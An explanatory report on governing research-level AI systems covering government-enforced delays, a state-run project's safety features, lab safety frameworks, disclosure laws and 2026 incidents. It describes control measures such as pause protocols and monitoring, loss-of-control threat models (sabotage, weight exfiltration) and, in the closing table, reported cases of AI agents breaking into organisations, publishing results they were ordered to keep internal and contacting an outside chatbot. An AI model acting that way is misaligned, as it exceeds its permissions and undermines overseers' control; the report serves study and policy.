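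The people making that decision must also choose whom the AIs will obey. Greenblatt would have the AIs answer to a group of people or a human-run institution, such as part of the US government. Corrigibility alone doesn't prevent a concentration of power, because an AI that faithfully obeyed one chief executive would also be corrigible.

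## Bring governments into the decision

Some people think no company, however well run, should decide alone what to do with a research-level system, because the risk falls on people who have no say in the company's choices. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company that goes ahead at those odds takes that risk for everyone, while its owners collect much of the gain if things go well.

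A company also can't make its rivals wait, because it has no right to inspect their data centres or cut off their supply of chips. A government can give itself those powers over companies on its territory and negotiate with other governments about companies elsewhere.

Labs may also need a government's help to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models' weights, according to a report by the research organisation RAND cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

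People who want governments involved have proposed three arrangements. A government could make companies wait, build the system itself, or join other governments in an organisation with the power to slow everyone down.

### Enforced delay

The plan that AI Lab Watch favours, building a trustworthy successor, depends on the US government to impose a delay on everyone. The government would probably also allow only allied projects with excellent security and control to have the weights of AGI-level models. Companies would keep their systems but couldn't go beyond a certain point.

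The post calls this nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control for keeping a dangerous technology in few hands. The lab would use its AGI to make the policy more attractive to the government, partly by making officials willing to accept greater burdens for it and partly by reducing those burdens. It would develop "carrots" that make it easier for others to accept limits, and "sticks" that make it easier for the United States to enforce them. A carrot might be a share in new medicines, and a stick might be a better way of finding hidden data centres.

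Amodei has proposed using similar tools for a different purpose. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, scales up AI quickly and denies its adversaries the equipment they need. It then offers other countries a share of the benefits if they support the coalition. AI Lab Watch objects that the democracies themselves should probably delay building wildly superintelligent AI. The strategy doesn't address this, so a coalition could take the lead without a plan for using the time it gains.

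Governments need time to enforce a delay. If a lab waits until it has AGI to warn officials, and its nearest rival is three months behind, they have about three months to understand the warning, agree on a policy and start enforcing it. AI Lab Watch therefore wants labs to keep policymakers informed about capabilities well before then, and to tell them about evidence of scheming as that evidence improves.

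The United States has also been giving up some of its leverage over China, because it can't threaten to withhold chips that are already in Chinese data centres. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips but licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors. Democrats are investigating how the Commerce Department approved chip sales to China, amid reports that the department paused an inquiry into suspected smuggling, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

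### A single state-run project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what should happen if the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel firms to accept defence contracts and lets it control the distribution of essential supplies, so it might not have to nationalise any company. It could in effect ban large training runs elsewhere by reserving the necessary computing power for its own project. Lawyers dispute whether the Act gives the government that much power, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

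She announces four priorities for the project but lists only three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is. It should stay able to give up on building AGI quickly if the evidence shows it can't do so safely. And it should plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how the United States could use its advantage without violence and without taking away its adversaries' sovereignty. She acknowledges that this last task may be impossible, in which case the project should put more weight on diplomacy.

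She then proposes seven safety features:

1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Urgent warnings travel through a system like CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
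2. **Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but keeping it halted requires approval from increasingly senior people. The person on duty to carry out halts has no contact with the model, so the model can't talk them out of it.
3. **Board oversight.** A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or forbids larger training runs and the use of models for particular kinds of research.
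4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the safety measures work. Another estimates the chance of a catastrophe and has no part in managing it, so it has less reason to shade its estimates.
5. **A geopolitics division.** This office tracks other countries' progress and prepares for crises such as stolen weights, a threatened military attack or an attempted coup by people inside the project.
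6. **A verification project.** Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are complying with an agreement to limit AI.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board limits how much authority AI systems can have and how much they can speed up research, so that people can keep up with reviewing it.

The board would have its greatest influence at a series of checkpoints. These could come before and after pretraining, before any internal use, and before the project gives a model access to more data, systems or computing power. At each one, the technical teams would present a safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

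Hastings-Woodhouse takes the approach partly from nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an advanced AI system. She accepts that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government running the project as she describes would therefore have to accept delays. A government that had set up the project to win a race would be strongly tempted to relax the rules.

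The project's main advantage over private companies is that it could apply one pause threshold without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore it. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for instance, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. Centralisation would remove competitive pressure within the United States, but not from China.

### An international body

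Altman and Pachocki have called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risks. They want it to enable "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". The Decoder, which quotes the post, finds this somewhat awkward beside the goals in the same post, which include building an automated AI researcher. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI intends to keep going until everyone agrees to slow down, but then much depends on how soon the organisation exists.

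Its members would also need a way to catch cheating. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which helps them tell a power programme from a weapons programme. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical difference between permitted and forbidden computation.

She suggests building controls into the chips. A chip might stop working without a current licence, or be unable to join a cluster large enough for a major training run. RAND concluded that such controls are possible in principle but could take several years to develop and deploy. Proponents of a more flexible design think they could build convincing prototypes in about 18 months. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as a site's electricity use or satellite images of undeclared data centres.

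Adversaries have worked together on verification before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests. This precedent is encouraging, but the joint testing came 14 years after the treaty, and AI developers are unlikely to have that long.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The US government's most prominent step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

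- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and its text leaves room for later legislation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. A company could comply fully and still decide for itself whether to train a stronger system.

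On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its other members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what part the federal government should play in oversight, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). If the period began in early October, the recommendations are due around the end of January.

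Other parts of the government have narrower roles. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. That gives officials some warning, but perhaps not about a model a lab never plans to release. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask whether recent changes in staff and leadership have weakened the centre. The Justice Department set up a task force in November, but Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

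The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims would limit how capable a model can be.

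Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The incident channel may be more useful, since a country that paused because of a dangerous discovery would need a quick way to tell the other side.

After the midterm elections, WilmerHale counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for Democrats, with a few seats unassigned. However, Trump can still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If every member voted, Democrats would need as many as 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override him.

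Some Republicans may be willing to help. Senator Ted Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, although he opposed Democrat John Hickenlooper's proposal for a special Senate committee on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. On 4 December, the Associated Press still expected Democrats to struggle, because Congress legislates slowly and Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back.

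### Power in the hands of the state

A state-run project might only move concentrated power from a company to a government, which already has an army and a police force. The government might also draft most of the labs' staff into the project, leaving few outsiders able to challenge it on technical grounds.

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to limit this danger by confining the board to questions of technical safety. The board could stop a model but not decide how to use it against an adversary. She suggests choosing its members roughly as the United States does for its nuclear safety bodies. For one of these, the president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The president could order an immediate halt to training, but the board would have the final say on whether to resume after a safety pause.

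These rules protect people from a reckless government better than from an abusive one. A system that did exactly what officials told it to could pass every safety check and still help a president spy on opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the problem but leaves most of it out of her paper, noting that a handful of technology companies already pose similar risks. Her plan for responding to an internal coup includes emergency shutdowns or military intervention. That might work against a group of rogue engineers, but not if the president were behind the coup and the army obeyed him.

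Enforced delay would concentrate power less, because several companies would have their own systems. But officials would still decide which projects count as allied and secure enough to have AGI.

### Starting a race

A national project could also convince other countries that they need one. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. China would have good reason to respond with its own programme, or to sabotage the American one. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the United States should prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary to threaten strikes if it believes the project is close to giving the United States a decisive advantage.

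Governments can misjudge a race. Several scientists on the original Manhattan Project later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of their haste. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a milder case of the same mistake in the panic over R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, because later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from existing trends.

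She would keep the people who track foreign progress strictly separate from those who build the system, because builders who want more money and fewer checks have an incentive to exaggerate how close the enemy is. If the project paused over a catastrophic risk, she would have the United States tell China, ideally with evidence China can verify, and seek a treaty.

Secrecy makes that harder, because the security that keeps China from stealing the weights also keeps it from seeing whether training has stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore put the verification team outside the project's secure core, where it could work with foreign experts without revealing anything about the models. This is sensible, but the team needs to be in place before the pause, and both governments must want the option of stopping.

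### A government that prefers speed

The US government may not want that option. In November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful". If a lab showed his officials a research-level system in the hope that they would enforce a delay, they might instead ask it to hurry, and the lab couldn't take the information back.

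AI Lab Watch replies that a lab can change the government's incentives as well as inform it. Officials who see a system replace top scientists, or catch one scheming, may become much more willing to make sacrifices for limits. But the same demonstration could make them want the system for themselves, particularly if they believe China is close behind. Evidence of scheming is therefore likely to help the case for delay more than another display of the system's capabilities.

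Supporters of regulation can also turn to Congress, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to question labs about how they test, use and monitor their models. A lab that expects the White House to press for speed could brief both parties in Congress at the same time. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, and a lab may well have to decide before then.

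## Commit in advance and let outsiders check

A lab can accept limits before any law requires them. It can make if-then commitments, in which it states in advance which capability will trigger which safeguard, tests its models for that capability, and shows the results to someone independent. For example, a lab might promise that if a model can do a junior researcher's job unaided, the lab will keep it away from training code until a second system monitors everything it does.

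A lab should decide early because people judge a safeguard more fairly before they know what they would have to give up for it. Once a lab has a finished model and a rival close behind, its staff have a motive to dispute any test result that would hold the model back. A published rule also gives employees and outsiders a definite standard to cite.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what companies put in these policies, including conditions for halting deployment and development, a timetable for tests, and internal and external oversight. The conditions for halting development matter most for a research-level system, because a company that never meant to release the system gives up nothing by promising not to release it.

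In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply one of its own rules when it announced that its model Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity under its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* points out that the company first published the framework in December 2023, well before models came near the abilities it covers. Without a threshold set in advance, OpenAI might have said nothing. But the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that the second version did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities, so the company had to work out much of its response when the model was already on its computers. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

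### What three frameworks require inside the company

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a separate danger because it could make AI systems harder to control. OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to go ahead.

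OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, has since described rules for the stages before release. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. Once staff use the model for practical work, OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that involves tools. These rules largely cover models that never reach customers. However, only the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may check decisions under these rules, and neither is independent of OpenAI.

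Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, defines the company's threshold for automated research quite precisely. Anthropic's models meet it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also meet it if AI capabilities start improving at double the usual rate, plausibly because of automated research and in a way that seems likely to speed up further.

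In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so the "effective scale" of models grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't by itself meet the threshold, because doubling the effort doesn't necessarily double the progress.

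The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold from what it thinks every lab should do. Its own plans include:

- running ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- logging all critical AI development, and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assessing its models' alignment, and testing the methods it uses to do so
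- publishing risk reports, which at least one disinterested outside expert reviews

The recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A lab should make a strong argument that even staff with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that even the chief executive can't bypass. The lab should also consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic commits to these standards only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

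This mattered in November, when Anthropic treated the threshold as reached. Its unconditional commitments were mostly to study, monitor and report. None required it to stop training or limit how much of the research its models do.

Google DeepMind (2025) extended its approach to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research. Version 3.0 of its framework set two levels for such abilities, which Pistillo quotes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary. A model reaches the first if it substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, and the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost. Doing one team's work is a much lower bar than doing the work of Anthropic's entire research staff.

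Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, added a further set of capability levels to help the company spot risks. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin. It also objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

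### A minimum for automated research

Companies could also adopt safeguards drawn up by others. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set based on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Several of its authors work at Chinese universities and laboratories, so the list is a useful guide to what people in both China and the United States might accept.

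Their lower threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering. They define this by comparing two losses. A lab has reached it if giving up its agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, the lab should:

1. thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and why it believes they are safe, without relying on AI to judge the evidence unless it has compelling reasons to trust that AI
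2. be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run nobody authorised

The higher threshold concerns speed. Agents reach it if they could quickly improve AI, say within a year, until it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do so with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, the lab should also:

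3. rapidly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally
4. have security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers, its own staff and the AI systems themselves from stealing its critical software

The leading labs may already have passed the lower threshold. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If that is right, taking the model away would cut their output by three-quarters, while laying off half of them would cut it by about half. The figure is self-reported, and a lab's progress also depends on computing power, but it suggests that the first two safeguards were due by spring 2026.

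Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as a way to help people communicate, and the thresholds are not binding. They also warn that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A lab that began when they published would have been ready in 2027 at the earliest.

### What a lab would disclose

Outsiders can't tell whether a lab has kept its commitments without knowing what happens inside it. Charnock and colleagues propose questions for labs to answer about any model they use for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The questions apply even if the public can use the same model. Labs would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

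| Category | Two of the questions | Public summary | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on tests relevant to automating AI research? What share of internal use runs on them, measured in computing power? | Broad or normalised figures | Detailed allocation of computing power |
| Usage | How long do models work without human steering? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | General kinds of task | Where in the training process models work, and with how much autonomy |
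| Safety measures | What safeguards are in place? How has the lab tested whether models can defeat them? | Alignment methods and an outline of the safeguards | Details that could help someone evade monitoring |
| Governance | Which uses does the lab prohibit? Who has access? | Main policies and procedures | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

The division in the last two columns is approximate. Charnock and colleagues leave companies to decide for now exactly what to publish, and call for more research on where the division should be.

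They recommend that a lab unwilling to answer everything start with four subjects: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the training process experts review. The last would be particularly useful to outsiders. If agents produce more work while the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewed share will fall, and readers could see this without learning any trade secrets.

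Labs would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Companies now publish most of their safety information when they release a model, so a model they never release could go unnoticed. A fixed schedule avoids this. To limit the burden, a lab whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its previous report.

A dishonest lab could still understate its risks. Charnock and colleagues think labs have only weak incentives to do this, because a written record could be used against them if the truth came out. That seems optimistic for a model that outsiders may never see. The scheme would work better if outsiders could inspect the lab as well as read its reports.

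Outside inspections can find security flaws. METR staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR later assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, with access to their most capable internal models.

### Secrecy and the speed of rivals

Kokotajlo argues that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He expects that, by default, only a few teams and executives would know what the newest system can do. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to judge whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Outside researchers who might have spotted a mistake wouldn't know there was anything to check. The same small group could also gain a great deal of power before anyone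 could object.

One objection to disclosure is that it helps competitors. McCandlish made this argument when defending the cuts to METR's report, and Charnock and colleagues partly accept it. If a lab reported moving much of its computing power to internal use, its rivals might automate their own research faster. Rivals might also learn about a new training run long before the model appeared.

Supporters of disclosure reply that a lab can report what its system can do, how it has misbehaved and what restrains it without explaining how to build it. Evaluators can see the rest under a confidentiality agreement. This deals well with the fear of giving away methods, but less well with the fear of starting a race, because a competitor may hurry as soon as it learns that automated research works. But competitors may find out anyway, since researchers move between labs and employees had already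 told journalists a good deal about the unreleased models of 2026. In that case, secrecy mostly keeps the information from the public and legislators.

Confidential reports address only part of Kokotajlo's complaint. A regulator and one team of evaluators would add some independent judgement, but they can't replace a whole research community. Labs would probably have to publish their evidence about alignment, including failures, to get help from that community.

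### What the law requires

Some governments already require reports on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main laws as they stood in January 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the start date for New York's law.

| Law | Date | Main duties that reach internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Publish how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Send the state a confidential risk summary every quarter. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days. |
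| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same framework and quarterly summaries. Report incidents within 72 hours. Register with the state. |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code published 10 July 2025, duties for general-purpose models began 2 August 2025 | For models within the Act's scope, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. Report serious incidents. |

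Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects certain employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

In both states, a company must review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a lab could run a research-level system for weeks and call it an experiment, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

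The reports may also be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a lab assesses in January and then gives new training, tools and connections to other systems every day in February. No single change seems important, but by March the system can do far more than in January. The lab decides which changes are large enough to disclose, so it could stay silent until the next quarterly summary.

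Even then, the state receives a summary rather than the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check it. Regulators could ask better questions if they knew which systems a company had, but they depend on the company to tell them about internal ones. New York's register will list the developers but not the systems they run.

European law is less certain. Pistillo writes that whether the AI Act covers internal deployment "remains an open question". The argument for coverage is that the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use" in the EU. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that a company's model counts as being on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent with tools and access to company computers would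 seem to meet that condition.

But the same recital says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks research aimed at a product isn't exempt, so a lab that uses AI to build its next commercial model probably couldn't rely on this exemption. He admits the boundary is unclear, since a general discovery about learning may end up in a product a year later.

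Kwon and Casper are more confident that the Act covers most internal systems in regular use. But they find that regulators would receive much less information about an internal model than about a public one. The Code requires a detailed report when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

One proposal is to base a lab's duties on what a system does, such as whether it does important work for the company or has access to sensitive infrastructure, so that the lab couldn't avoid them by calling its use research. A limit on the computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify but wouldn't follow the risk as closely. Proposed penalties include a ban on releasing products until the lab complies and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal system.

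These laws leave most of the substance to the companies, which can put their voluntary promises and their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary under the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework covers measures that may go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements such as those in SB 53. A company can therefore weaken a voluntary promise and still comply with the law.

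### Whether companies keep their word

Anthropic made the best-known change. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after it put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

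Anthropic explained that no single company controls the overall risk. It said that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It later clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

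The argument is reasonable, but competitors are likely to be close whenever a pause would matter most. Outsiders therefore have little reason to rely on a pledge that lapses when competitors are close.

Many people had relied on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. The commenter addressed this to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

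The old policy imposed extra duties if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy set a much higher threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it can automate the work of the entire research staff or double the pace of progress. There is no evidence that Anthropic made the change to avoid the old duties. The new policy addresses the danger of sabotage by internal AI systems separately, and it requires regular risk reports.

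Anthropic's record of smaller changes is mixed. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to cover sophisticated insiders. But in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, since outsiders can see each change. By July 2026, though, it was on its fifth version of the policy that year, which makes it hard to know what any promise will mean in a year.

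Outside evaluators who work inside a lab could notice sooner when it isn't following its own policies. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding such evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). American nuclear plants offer a precedent, as they have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, Kwon and Casper note.

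An invited evaluator might lack a nuclear inspector's independence. The inspector works for the state, and the plant's owner can't send him or her home after a critical report. An AI company that chooses its evaluators can end the arrangement or decide what they may publish. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report left readers unable to tell how much of the missing material concerned trade secrets and how much concerned danger. The pledges would mean more if evaluators could say publicly whether the cuts had changed their conclusions, and if the company had to give a reason for dismissing an evaluator. The outside auditors that companies accepted under the White House Accord raise the same problem, because the government doesn't appoint them.

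Financial pressure makes these commitments harder to keep. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, September 2026). Investors who buy at such valuations expect fast growth, and a long pause could wipe out much of what they paid. Executives and staff who own shares would also lose money. The disclaimer in Anthropic's filing about Amodei's essay was probably a legal precaution, but it gave investors no reason to expect a slowdown.

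However, selling shares makes a company disclose information. Anthropic's November statements about its threshold for automated research, for example, appeared in stock-market filings. Such statements carry more legal weight than a voluntary policy because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties. But securities law exists to protect investors, so a danger that falls mainly on other people may not affect the share price enough for the company to have to disclose it.

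## Is an unreleased model a safer one?

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that much of the harm from a model could happen before its release. Labs and outside evaluators, including METR, had concentrated on testing models just before release, which could be too late. This argument contradicts the view that release is the main source of danger. Companies that withhold their strongest model usually hold that view, and laws that require the fullest report when a model goes on the market reflect it.

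### Danger before release

Testing before sale works well for cars and toys, because they mostly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, and METR describes three ways this can happen while the model is still inside the company:

- Theft. Somebody steals the weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model, and uses them to do harm.
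- Misuse by insiders. Employees use the model for their own ends, or a few people decide in secret what to do with it.
- Loss of control. An agent pursues goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company or try to win human supporters, and this could begin during training.

Of these risks, theft is the hardest to prevent by restricting use of the model. A company can close public access to stop strangers from using the model, and end internal use to stop staff from misusing it, but the weights can still be stolen. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them. It wants labs to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before staff use it widely.

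Two thefts in 2026 were less serious because the intruders could use a model but apparently didn't get its weights. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for running public models. According to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos in the spring through a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors, who then let colleagues in. A lab's insiders therefore include its contractors' staff.

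The less restricted versions that staff use for research add to the danger from insiders. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that a malicious employee could use one to plan a large cyberattack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares an accident with an internal model to an aeroplane on a test flight crashing into people on the ground.

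### What only release can cause

METR accepts that testing a model before release prevents serious harms, such as outsiders using it for cybercrime or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It thinks this testing is probably necessary. A popular model will have some users who want to do harm, even if such people are only a tiny share of the public.

Releasing a model adds these dangers to the earlier ones without removing any. The lab still holds the weights, its staff still use the model, and its researchers are already testing the next one. So if a lab took equal care in both cases, keeping a given model internal would expose outsiders to less misuse.

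But a lab may take less care with a model it doesn't plan to release, because it has less reason to build safeguards for customers or to expect outsiders to look for faults. The public also can't prepare for abilities it doesn't know about. METR gives the example that people can learn to distrust photographs once they know image generators can produce convincing fakes. METR concedes that secrecy offers some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of.

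### The incidents of 2026

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described trouble with a model built to work unattended for long periods. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ten days later, and OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) in August. More cases emerged in September, and Tom's Hardware collected many of them in *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

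| When | Model and status | Harm | Who found it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | OpenAI's long-horizon model, in limited internal use | Published results it had orders to keep inside the company | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| From April | Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all under test | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic, in July | Anthropic |
| By early July | OpenAI agents, status unclear | Opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Unclear; OpenAI notified the agency after 84 days | Tom's Hardware |
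| 11–13 July | An internal-only OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol, both under test | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | OpenAI |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model, in training | Contacted an outside chatbot; no known harm | OpenAI's monitoring | Tom's Hardware |

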